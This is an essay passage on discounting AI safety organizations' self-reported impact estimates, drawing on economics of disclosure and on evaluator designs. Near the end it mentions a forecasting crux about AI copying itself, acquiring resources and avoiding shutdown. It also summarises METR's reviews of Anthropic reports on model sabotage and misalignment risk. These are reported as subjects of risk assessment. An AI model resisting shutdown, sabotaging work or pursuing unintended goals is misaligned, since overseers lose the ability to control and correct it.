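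Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argued that Borjas and Breznau's finding depended on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau had grouped the disciplines in a way that left four teams in categories of their own, so the analysis effectively ignored those teams' 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute, reports that they tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, the original and two close variants. They also objected that Borjas and Breznau never explained why adjusting for discipline should reveal an effect that was barely visible without it.

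Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied that there was a coding error and saw no need for a correction. In the original paper, they had run 883 versions of their own and, using a looser test of significance, found an effect in 88.2% of them. In another version of the reply, Breznau and Borjas point out that the critics have checked more than ten studies and found every one unreliable, which suggests that the critics may be biased themselves. That suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the question about the four teams.

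The experiment is therefore weak evidence that views affect results. Only nine teams favoured tougher laws, and the answer depends on how to classify sociologists and political scientists. Borjas and Breznau had called their analysis exploratory and said that the effect could be anywhere from small to large. A commenter on the blog post wondered which result a supporter of immigration would want, since some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare.

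A larger project comes closer to testing the effect of an author's interest in a finding. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 457 researchers reanalysed the data behind 100 published studies, with at least five working on each. The original authors had reported an average effect of 0.73 standard deviations, and the new analysts found 0.49. The medians were closer, at 0.43 and 0.35. In 74% of the reanalyses, the new analyst reached the same conclusion as the original authors.

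A striking result could help the original authors' careers, while the new analysts had much less at stake. But the same gap could appear if journals prefer to publish studies with large effects. The paper also notes that the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller effects.

### Would the effect be larger or smaller in AI safety?

People who estimate the impact of AI safety work have much more freedom than drug companies, because AI safety programmes have no equivalent of a clinical trial. A drug company usually has a trial and a price, and its reviewers can dispute the assumptions that connect them.

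Estimates of the impact of AI safety work also start from a less clear question. In an earlier experiment, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their answers differed widely. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argued that this was mainly because the teams had understood the question differently. A question such as "How much good does this fellowship do?" is far more open to interpretation than the one about referees.

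More freedom makes a large bias possible, but authors won't necessarily use all of that freedom. In the Canadian drug figures, the geometric midpoint of the reviewers' range was about $246,000 per QALY, and the manufacturers' average was lower by a factor of 1.8. If interest had the same effect in AI safety, an organization's estimate of its own work would be about 1.8 times too high.

But the reviewers' range was narrow, and the manufacturers' estimates were about one and a half times as far from its middle as its favourable end was. The Center for AI Safety thought that plausible research weights could produce results more than a thousand times apart. An author whose estimate was proportionally as far outside that range would exaggerate by a factor of about 200, which is hard to believe of an organization that gave its own summer course such a low score. A typical author could easily exaggerate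 by a factor of more than 1.8, though, because doubling an uncertain weight in AI safety keeps it well within the range colleagues would accept, while a drug company can't acceptably double the benefit seen in a trial.

AI safety authors also face less scrutiny. A company that submits an analysis to a government knows that a specialist will check it, while an AI safety estimate may get a few good comments or none. However, a company that expects its opening figure to be cut has a reason to inflate it, which an author who expects no negotiation doesn't have.

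An author's interest may have a smaller effect in AI safety, because less money is usually at stake. A government's decision to pay for a cancer drug can be worth far more to its manufacturer than most AI safety programmes spend in a year. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias in small projects comes mainly from optimism and other errors of judgement, while deliberate misstatement becomes more important in big projects under strong political pressure. If this is right, AI safety organizations should be more prone to optimism than to deliberate misstatement.

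However, a sum that is small in global terms can still matter a lot to the author. AI Safety Camp's organizers thought it might close for lack of $28,000. A drug company with 20 products can more easily survive a rejection. Low stakes also do little to reduce optimism, because people can be optimistic without having anything to gain.

AI safety has no equivalent of the $50,000 limit either. A company whose drug costs $60,000 per QALY knows exactly how far that estimate has to fall, and how much it could gain. Bell and colleagues found relatively few ratios between $50,000 and $100,000, as one would expect if analysts were adjusting borderline results to get under the limit. But the median ratio in industry-sponsored studies was only $13,083, so most of those studies can't have been borderline cases. Sponsors seem to get favorable results even when the limit is not close.

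Without a limit, an AI safety organization gains less from a small exaggeration because no particular figure guarantees a grant. Some funders may hardly use published estimates, judging by the rejection emails that contained no numbers. But a limit also gives an author a reason to stop exaggerating once the estimate meets it. If donors instead rank programmes against each other, as they could with the video makers, a higher score is always better, and an author who suspects that competitors are exaggerating has a reason to do the same.

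## How much should a reader discount an estimate because of who made it?

The *genetic fallacy* is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source. A fellowship does the same amount of good no matter who estimates it, and if the estimate is wrong, a critic should be able to point to the mistake. On this view, someone who marks down the Center for AI Safety's score for its social event because the Center built the model hasn't found out which input is too high.

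The objection is right about anything readers can check. Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising statement about rocks without giving reasons. The listener thinks the geologist is probably right and the teenager probably wrong, which is sensible when the only evidence is who is speaking. Once a speaker gives a detailed argument with references, the listener can judge the argument, and who the speaker is matters much less.

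Anyone can run the code for the Center's model, so it makes no difference who did the multiplication. But the weight of 100 for research on power aversion is the Center's own judgement, and a reader who knows nothing about the topic can judge it only by how much they trust the Center. The source also matters because readers can't check arguments that an author left out.

### A worked example

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) explains how to treat a rough estimate from an honest author. It borrows a method from a beer-rating site, which in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. For charities, the reader starts with a *prior*, a view of what charities typically achieve, and moves further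 towards the estimate the more reliable it is. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics.

An author with an interest in the result adds one more term. In powers of ten, the model is:

log(reported value) = log(true value) + tilt + noise

The tilt is how far the author's interests push the number up, and the noise is honest error. If everything follows a normal distribution, the reader's best guess at log(true value) is:

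μ + s² / (s² + n² + u²) × (r − k − μ)

Here r is the log of the reported value, and the prior has centre μ and standard deviation s. The noise has standard deviation n. The reader expects a tilt of k, with an uncertainty of u.

Suppose a fellowship reports doing 100 times as much good per dollar as a typical programme, so r is 2. The prior is centred on 1 (a log of 0) with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, so about two-thirds of programmes fall between 0.32 and 3.2. The noise has the same standard deviation. With no tilt, the fraction in the formula is 0.25 / 0.5, so the reader moves halfway from 0 to 2 and reaches 1, a multiple of 10. If the reader expects a tilt of half a power of ten, also with that standard deviation, the fraction is 0.25 / 0.75. The reader subtracts the tilt from 2 to get 1.5, then moves a third of the way there from 0 and reaches 0.5, a multiple of about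 3.2.

The cut from 100 to 10 would apply whoever made the estimate. Only the cut from 10 to 3.2 comes from the author's interest, and uncertainty about the tilt accounts for slightly more of it than the expected tilt does. A reader who knew that the tilt was exactly half a power of ten could subtract it and would settle on 5.6. A reader who thought the author as likely to underestimate as to overestimate, but was as uncertain about the tilt as the reader who settles on 3.2, would settle on 4.6.

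(These figures are medians. The averages are higher, at about 14 without the tilt and 5 with it, because a few very good programmes pull them up.)

The right discount also depends on the size of the claim:

| Reported value | Reader's estimate, no tilt | Reader's estimate, with tilt | Extra discount for the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 times |
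| 1,000 | 32 | 6.8 | 4.6 times |

A fixed discount, such as dividing by three if the author has a stake, therefore cuts modest claims too much and extravagant ones too little. GiveWell similarly criticized people who multiply a suspicious figure by 10% or 20% and consider the result conservative.

Readers have to supply the inputs themselves, and some matter more than others. Using the factor of 1.8 from the Canadian drug reviews as the expected tilt only raises the answer from 3.2 to 3.8. The spread of the prior makes a much bigger difference:

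| Standard deviation of the prior, in powers of ten | No tilt | With tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |

A reader who distrusts the author but thinks programmes differ enormously ends up at the same estimate, 10, as one who trusts the author but thinks programmes differ less. In the comments on GiveWell's post, David Barry applied the same reasoning to an estimate of $100 per life saved by deworming charities. His adjusted figure was $4,500 if the middle 95% of such charities differed by up to a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differed by up to a factor of 10.

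Nobody knows the spread for AI safety. The Center's own scores run from 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship to 29,000 for the social, but a reader can't use them to set the prior, because the prior is supposed to correct estimates like these. Toby Ord of Giving What We Can pointed out that some interventions do harm, and a log scale can't represent negative numbers. People dispute whether AI safety work does more good than harm, so the model can only estimate how large the benefit probably is if there is one.

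### When should silence count against a programme?

Economists have also studied what to conclude when an organization publishes no estimate. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be as vague as he likes. If he promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because he would have promised seven if there were seven. If he promises nothing, they assume the box is empty, so he does best by telling them the exact number.

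Here is an example of the *unravelling argument*. Suppose five fellowships could prove that 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their graduates found jobs in AI safety. If all five keep quiet, donors assume that each has the average rate, 30%, so the two above the average publish. The average for the remaining three is 20%, so the one with 30% publishes too. That leaves an average of 15%, so the one with 20% publishes. Donors then know that the silent fellowship is the worst.

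Grossman assumed that sellers can disclose information for free, that buyers can check it afterwards at no cost, and that buyers know the seller has it. He excluded claims like being the world's best ulcer doctor, because nobody can say what "best" means. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman choosing what to tell a customer, provided the customer can detect when the salesman is withholding information.

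A fellowship can prove how many graduates found jobs, but not how many it caused to enter the field or what their research is worth. Donors also can't tell whether a silent programme has bad results or no results. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, showed that this second problem stops the unravelling, because a firm with bad news can hide among firms with no news. If the example also included five fellowships that had never followed up their graduates, and their true rates also averaged 30%, the fellowships with 10% and 20% would now stay silent, because the average for all seven silent ones would be 26%. Thomas-Walters found no training programme that had published a comparison with applicants it narrowly rejected. Most had probably never made one, so donors shouldn't take their silence as a sign of bad results.

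Hummel and colleagues found that unravelling also fails when the scale has no worst value. The apple buyers can assume an unlabelled box is empty, but a donor who thinks safety work can backfire has no obvious worst figure to assume.

Even when the conditions hold, readers may not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran an experiment with 324 people. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher. About 95% of those with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding it earned them more because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Players reached full disclosure only in a version where they swapped roles and learned the true number after every round, which is feedback that donors to AI safety never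 get.

The argument still holds for facts that a programme must know and could easily publish, such as its budget, the number of participants or the response rate of a survey. If a programme publishes survey results without the response rate, a donor can reasonably assume the rate was very low.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who announces one test publicly but can run more in private and reveal only some of the results. If the receiver is unsure enough how many more tests the sender can run, and selective disclosure would benefit the sender, the sender does worse than one who could commit to a single test. An AI safety organization can rerun a spreadsheet in minutes, so announcing its method in advance may not earn it much trust unless it also shows that there were no other versions.

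### What can an author convey without proof?

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows the true value, wants the receiver to act as if it were higher, and can make any claim but cannot prove it. They found that the sender can convey only a range in which the value lies, and can convey more information when the two sides want similar things.

Suppose programme quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each organizer wants donors to act as if the programme were 10 points better than it is. If the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error, organizers can credibly send at most two messages, "below 30" and "above 30". Donors treat the first as 15 and the second as 65, the middle of each range. An organizer whose programme is at 30 wants donors to act on 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Organizers of worse programmes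 prefer 15, because 65 is too far above what they want, and organizers of better programmes prefer 65. If organizers want only one extra point, up to seven ranges are possible. If they want 25 or more, donors learn nothing from the messages.

In this model, donors who understand the organizers' motives aren't fooled on average, but they can't distinguish a programme at 35 from one at 95. The organizers lose too, since those with excellent programmes can't prove it.

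The result holds only if organizers don't want to exaggerate without limit. Sobel (2007) points out in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk* that words convey nothing if every sender wants the same response whatever the truth. An ordinary seller's unproven claims about quality are therefore uninformative, because the seller of a bad product is just as keen to call it good. AI safety organizations may be different, because someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason not to take money from better work. The Center for AI Safety, for example, replaced a course that it had scored poorly. But if an organization always wants the largest possible grant, its unproven claims deserve no more weight than the ordinary seller's, which is none.

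Other assumptions of the theory don't hold for AI safety. The organizer doesn't know the true value, so part of any error is an honest mistake. Donors don't know how much a particular organizer wants to exaggerate. Some claims can be proved, and being caught in a false one damages the organizer's reputation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of laboratory experiments, found that senders tend to be more truthful than the theory predicts, but that receivers also tend to trust them more than they should.

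### Discounting twice, or only some authors

GiveWell wrote that its prior for charities was sceptical partly because it kept finding unwarranted optimism in the estimates it checked. That experience is evidence of how much people exaggerate, which is the tilt. A reader who uses it to set the tilt and also to lower the prior counts the same optimism twice. In the example, lowering the centre of the prior from 1 to 0.32 while keeping the tilt cuts the answer from 3.2 to 1.5.

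Readers can also repeat a correction that the author has already made. Holton allowed for response bias at AI Safety Camp by using a lower conversion rate from career records. A reader who halves Holton's result because grateful alumni are more likely to answer surveys is adjusting for survey bias in a number that didn't come from the survey.

A more common mistake is probably to discount only the estimates made by people one dislikes. Suppose two fellowships with the same stake both report 100, and a donor applies the tilt to only one of them. The donor will value that one at 3.2 and the other at 10, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the uneven discount. If the donor applied the same discount to both, their values would be equal. In general, a uniform discount doesn't change the ranking of equally uncertain estimates.

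Critics can be biased in the other direction. If a rejected applicant says that a funder's grants do a tenth as much good as typical ones, a reader who ignores the applicant's grievance will conclude that they do 0.32 times as much good, and one who allows for it will conclude 0.7 times. It helps to decide how much bias to assume before seeing the estimate, and to ask whether the same connection would have seemed important if the estimate had been low.

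An estimator's commitment to a cause is harder to adjust for than a financial interest, because commitment can come with knowledge. AI specialists predicted AI test scores better than superforecasters did, so a reader who discounted the specialists' forecasts because of their enthusiasm would have been less accurate. A reader who can't separate the effects of commitment and knowledge should be more uncertain about the bias, but not necessarily expect a larger one.

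### Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Readers can learn from a disclosure that an estimate is likely to be biased, but the disclosure doesn't remove the bias. Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp has two versions, and only one mentions that Arb's directors had friends at the camp, but both give the same cost per researcher. Anyone who discounts only for disclosed ties would have trusted the version without the disclosure more, which rewards authors for disclosing less.

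Readers also tend to make too little use of what they know about a sender's motives. In most of the experiments that Blume and colleagues review, the receivers know what the sender stands to gain. In one, by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz, a seller knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality and could tell a buyer anything about it. Many buyers believed the seller's statements, which they should have ignored, and often paid more than the asset was worth.

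In experiments on expert advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that making experts' incentives transparent can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. They also found that even experts known to be unbiased tended to recommend what the decision maker already favoured, and that decision makers discounted their advice. An evaluator with no financial tie to AI safety could likewise tell donors what they hope to hear.

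In theory, disclosing a conflict of interest can even reduce what readers learn. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who reveals information about products to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. If buyers can see which products are profitable, steering stops working, and the seller may reveal less. Readers could similarly learn less about AI safety work if they dismissed every evaluator who admitted a tie to a programme, since the people who know a programme best usually have one.

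Disclosing conflicts of interest is still useful if readers adjust for them. In the worked example, a reader who learns of a tie can lower their estimate from 10 to 3.2.

### Checking inputs instead

Readers can do better than a blanket discount by checking each input and discounting only those they can't verify. A blanket discount also applies to inputs that an organization's interests can hardly affect, such as a cost that appears in audited accounts.

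Suppose the fellowship's claim of 100 depends on two doubtful inputs, the share of placements that it caused and the value of each placement. Each input contributes half of the expected bias, half of the uncertainty about that bias and half of the noise. Someone then follows up with the people on the waiting list and finds that the fellowship overstated the share of placements it caused by a factor of two. The claim falls to 50, but the reader's estimate rises from 3.2 to 5.3.

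The estimate rises because the reader had expected a larger error. By cutting the estimate from 100 to 3.2, the reader assumed a 32-fold overstatement, or a factor of 5.6 in each input, but the check found a factor of only two. If the check had found no error, the estimate would have risen to 7.5. It would have fallen only if the check had found an overstatement greater than 5.6. An organization that expects readers to discount its figures can therefore benefit from a check that finds a mistake.

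This calculation treats the two inputs as independent. If the same person chose both, a reader has reason to trust one less if the other is greatly exaggerated, and more if the other is accurate.

The dispute over Trazzi's TikTok channel is an example. Once someone has seen the platform's records, the figure of 160 viewer minutes per dollar needs no discount for having come from Trazzi, apart from any doubt about the costs. His quality weight of 1.0 does need a discount, because it is a judgement about his own work. A reader who thinks the weight should be 0.3 can multiply 160 by 0.3 to get 48 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar, without deciding whether Trazzi was biased.

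Checking an estimate also catches errors unrelated to motive. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports major problems in one of the most prominent sources of cost-effectiveness estimates for aid. A reader who looked only at who made those estimates could have missed the problems.

Readers can't check some inputs, such as the relevance of a research topic, but they can substitute their own estimates. Someone who thinks power aversion is 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, rather than 100 times, can lower the score of the Center's hypothetical prize from 9,900 to roughly 990. The Center's interests then no longer affect that input, although the reader's own interests may.

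## What forms of independent or adversarial estimation have been tried or proposed?

Readers can replace a weight they disagree with in an estimate, but they can't inspect a funder's files or contact the applicants a fellowship rejected. That work falls to an evaluator, who also has incentives. People have tried to manage those incentives by changing who picks the evaluator, who pays, and how freely an author can adjust the inputs. Some have tried *adversarial estimation*, in which people with opposing views or interests produce or test the estimate.

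### Evaluating the evaluators

Giving What We Can counts more than a dozen organizations that make grants or recommend charities based on impact, and some of them disagree about the same cause. It used to choose between these organizations partly by reputation. In 2023 it began to examine their work, so that someone outside each organization would read private documents and publish a verdict.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, was impressed by Longview's network and careful reasoning. He saw some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations. He found no important considerations missing from the grant he checked most closely from the fund, but he had no direct experience in its technical area, so he had to rely on Longview and its advisers for most of the key premises. For an older grant, he compared Longview's forecasts with public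 information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as forecast. He saw only one project that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then rejected, which isn't enough to show how well Longview tells good projects from bad ones.

The research team could spend only about ten researcher-days on each organization, and planning and internal discussion took up much of that.

Giving What We Can also had a large stake in the answer. It had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the public reports on them. Townsend disclosed this near the top of his report, and Giving What We Can stopped handling the fund's communications partway through the evaluation. He also criticized his employer's public reports for leaving out the case against a grant, which Longview's internal documents almost always considered.

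Giving What We Can planned to put money from its own Risks and Resilience Fund into whatever it recommended, so an overly favorable evaluation would have hurt its own fund. But it also had an incentive to be lenient, because it needed funds to recommend. Townsend gave the lack of alternatives as one reason for choosing Longview's fund.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* also gave the Long-Term Future Fund a top rating, though Townsend thought that fund had more room to improve its processes. Donors learned how the two funds worked, but Townsend found no good reason to prefer either for their next dollar, and Giving What We Can split the money equally.

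Giving What We Can's reviews of other causes show that it is willing to withhold its endorsement. In 2024, it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' charity recommendations, but it endorsed that organization's grants programme, which had changed several of its procedures after an unfavourable review the year before. Most evaluations in this field have not had as good a result.

Reviewers can still be uncomfortably close to those they review. Two of the three outsiders Townsend thanked for comments on his draft worked at Founders Pledge, which had its own fund for catastrophic risks. Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate that fund the following year.

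### Who picks the grant, and who pays the reviewer?

AI Safety Camp hired its own evaluator, Arb, which led critics to ask how frank a paid evaluator could be. A funder could avoid this problem by reserving part of its grant money for outside reviews, so that the grantee neither chooses nor pays the reviewer. In AI safety, this idea has mostly come up in comment threads, such as the one about the Long-Term Future Fund's video game, where people suggested reserving 2% or more.

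Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $40,000 a year. Two percent of the total is $80,000, which would buy eight reviews at the $10,000 that Arb charged. If a lottery picks the eight grants and half of them succeeded, the success rate for all 100 is uncertain by about 33 percentage points in either direction. Five such funds could together pay for 40 reviews, which would cut the uncertainty to about 15 points.

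The reviewer would now depend on the funder, who also wants the grants to look good. Pooling helps with this too, because no single fund could drop a reviewer over one harsh verdict. The contract could also require publication whatever the result. Such a clause would have prevented the doubts about the unpublished work that the Long-Term Future Fund commissioned. The World Bank has a similar safeguard in its evaluation group, which reports to the board instead of to the managers whose projects it rates.

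A funder could also let anyone review its grants, then pay for the good reviews. The executive director of EA Funds suggested paying $2,000 for any review that EA Forum readers rated highly enough, but admitted that people could game the scheme to some extent.

The scheme rewards whatever forum readers like, and it leaves the reviewer with the risk of not being paid. A reviewer who thinks they have a one in three chance of earning the $2,000 can expect about $670, which pays for 13 hours at $50 an hour. That is enough time for a quick look at a famous grant, but not for tracing 100 former students. A careful but dull finding that an average grant had average results would probably earn nothing.

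Judges could avoid the popularity problem by scoring a review's methods without seeing its conclusion, much as participants in the immigration experiment scored each other's methods. The fund could then pay for a review with sound methods even if its managers disliked the conclusion.

### Reviewing applications in public

Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, described a database of people and projects seeking money to reduce existential risk from AI, with reviews and comments meant for donors to read before giving. Brooks argued that new donors could not see what experienced grantmakers thought because those opinions stayed in private conversations. A person who wrote good reviews could also build a public record and become a grantmaker.

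Brooks (2026), in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, announced the first round in June. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 per successful application. The team set aside $100,000 of the $1 million for the top commenters, as budgets for making their own grants. This gives outsiders a reason to do evaluation that nobody would otherwise pay for. Brooks did not say how the top commenters would be chosen. If users vote for them, commenters will do best by saying things that other users like.

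The three official reviewers were Gavin Leech, who co-founded Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, who co-wrote the video ranking. They know the field well, largely because they have worked in it and funded it. They have probably trained, hired or judged some of the applicants before.

The plans also became less open. In April, Brooks promised that all applications, reviews and funding decisions would be public. By June, applicants could keep sensitive details private, and donors had to contact the team to see private comments from reviewers and other funders. Reviewers may be franker in private, but the change restores part of the information gap that the site was supposed to close.

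Brooks listed low-quality reviews, popularity contests and harm from public criticism among the risks. One possible response to the last risk was to show negative comments only to verified funders. A project with six endorsements and six objections would then look the same to the public as one with six endorsements and none.

Ethan Cole, a commenter, worried that reviewers would follow the first few opinions or trust recognizable names. Cole suggested collecting everyone's initial view in private and then recording how it changed after discussion. Brooks replied that the team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round.

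That choice can matter a lot with only three reviewers. Suppose each new reviewer goes halfway from their own opinion to the average of the scores they can already see. The first reviewer's opinion then gets 62.5% of the weight in the final average, instead of a third. The scores will also be closer together than the reviewers' real opinions, so a donor will think the reviewers agree more than they do.

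The team aimed to make its decisions by July 28. Grantees must publish brief updates every quarter, so the first evidence of what the round achieved will be the grantees' evaluations of their own work.

### Scoring by language models

A language model has no salary at stake and can read far more applications than a person. Manifund built a tool called Manival to take advantage of this. The user lists what matters in a grant, such as the team's expertise or how its plan is supposed to work. One model searches the web and scores each item, with reasons, and another combines the scores into an overall verdict. The user can also ask the tool to imitate a particular grantmaker's judgement.

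Manival's makers expected it to be most useful for finding promising projects, and didn't want people to defer to it. An early user who tried it on an applicant they knew was surprised by the low score. Manival had found plenty of information about the team but marked the applicant down for providing none.

Better models will make fewer mistakes like that one, but they may not correct for applicants' bias in their own favor, because most of the public text about a small project comes from the project itself. Suppose a project exaggerates its value by a factor of 3, and a model takes the geometric average of the estimates on ten pages. If eight pages repeat the project's claims and the other two are accurate, the model's estimate will be 2.4 times too high. An applicant could raise it further by publishing more pages.

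Manifund could measure this effect by giving the tool two descriptions of the same project with identical facts, one written by the applicant and one by a sceptic, and comparing the scores. A large difference would mean the tool was responding to how the applicant presented the project. Manifund could also repeat the test with instructions from different users, since in Olds's experience with Impact List, the models tended to agree with their users.

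A model also can't use information that nobody has written down. A commenter warned Manival's makers about *adverse selection*, meaning that a project may be asking the public for money because better-informed funders have already turned it down. One of the makers replied that users could have the tool look for signs of this, such as a large funder that supported a project once and then stopped. But funders rarely publish their rejections, so the tool would miss most of them. The same maker also thought the money wasted this way was negligible compared with the benefits of growing the field.

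### Several evaluators with separate budgets

When a committee has to agree on a score, its members may drift towards choices that nobody will object to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money has come mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, reduces the need for agreement. Each evaluator states how much good an organization would do with its first dollars and how quickly the value of further dollars falls. Software then gives each evaluator a separate budget and spends it on the applications that evaluator values most, accounting for what the others have already funded. The donors set the size of each budget.

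Suppose three evaluators score two projects out of 10. One project gets 9, 2 and 2, and the other gets three 5s. A committee that averages the scores will choose the second project, by 5 to 4.3. With separate budgets, the evaluator who gave the 9 can fund the first project alone. The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, which suits hits-based giving. The process also protects an unusual project from a shared prejudice.

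But an applicant now has to impress only one evaluator, so a single evaluator's mistake can be enough for the applicant to succeed. If six evaluators make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and a project's true value is 1, the highest of their six scores will be about 2.3 on average. The problem is worse for projects that do harm. If each evaluator has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one, the chance that at least one of the six makes this mistake is 47%.

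The fund publishes its grants and their amounts, but donors would also need to know how the projects turned out to judge the evaluators. Because the evaluators have separate budgets, donors could then compare projects that only one evaluator wanted with those that had broad support. If the projects with only one supporter did better, donors could give more money to the evaluators who picked them.

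### Fixing the inputs before seeing the results

Authors can still steer an estimate if they choose its inputs after seeing how each choice would change the result. Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering a trial's main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for treating or preventing cardiovascular disease, all funded by an American government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found that the treatment improved the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other research practices changed over the same years, so registration may not explain the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

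A training programme could similarly publish, before looking up any of its alumni, what counts as working in AI safety, how it will treat people it can't find, what share of the placements it will claim credit for and how many years of research each one is worth. MATS's 2024 survey could support a figure of 78% or 49%, depending on whether independent researchers counted. If MATS had fixed the definition beforehand, readers would have known that it hadn't picked the higher figure afterwards.

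This wouldn't stop an author from choosing generous inputs at the start. Someone who has run a course for five years can guess which definition will make it look good. An organization could let a sceptic choose some of the inputs, or ask an advocate and a sceptic to fill in the same model separately.

Suppose these two estimators differ by a factor of 2 on five inputs and by a factor of 20 on the sixth, with the advocate always higher. Their results will be 640 times apart, too far to be useful as an estimate. But they now know that settling the sixth input would reduce the gap to a factor of 32, so a donor who can afford only one study can choose to study that input.

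Publishing the midpoint would create a new incentive to exaggerate. If the final number is the geometric mean of the two estimates, the advocate can double it by quadrupling their own. American baseball deals with a similar problem in salary disputes through *final-offer arbitration*, in which the player and the team each name a figure and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. An extreme offer is likely to lose, so each side has a reason to be moderate. In AI safety, it would be hard to find an arbitrator whom both sides trusted and who could tell which figure was more accurate.

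### Making opponents work together

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence could settle the matter. Its earlier persuasion tournament had ended with AI specialists and superforecasters still disagreeing widely. The institute recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

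The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them, and looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The institute wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that the participants wouldn't have to wait until 2100 to learn something. It then measured how much each answer was expected to change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI.

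| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank by about 5 percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its forecast. In relative terms the two groups hardly converged, since the worried group's forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end.

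One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 1 point of the remaining 20-percentage-point gap. The two groups disagreed much less about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could do such damage.

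This design stops either side from choosing the questions alone or arguing against a caricature. It may also make participants stubborn, because the organizers picked them for their disagreement and put them on opposing teams. The project did not produce the single number a donor might need. But it showed that the groups did not disagree simply because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, and it found that most of the evidence they would get by 2030 was unlikely to bring their views closer together.

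People might find it easier to agree on impact estimates than on the chance of an existential catastrophe. For example, a fellowship's director and a rejected applicant could disagree about how many alumni would have entered the field without the fellowship, but they could get an answer within a few years by following up with people on the waiting list. They would probably never agree on the value of a year of research, though.

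### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic publishes reports on how dangerous its own models are, and METR has reviewed several of them. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw unredacted drafts and unpublished evidence and interviewed staff. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by the models was very low. METR (2026) found that a later report, on the risk that AI would automate AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review to go with planned changes to the report, and published both versions.

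*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) considered the danger that models would pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of this causing a catastrophe was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its alignment training, which is meant to give models the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

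The counterfactual impact of Anthropic's safety work depends partly on how capable its models were. If they were too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk would have been low even with much poorer safety work, so Anthropic can't attribute the low figure entirely to its safety teams. The same safeguards could matter a great deal once the models are stronger, or they could fail.

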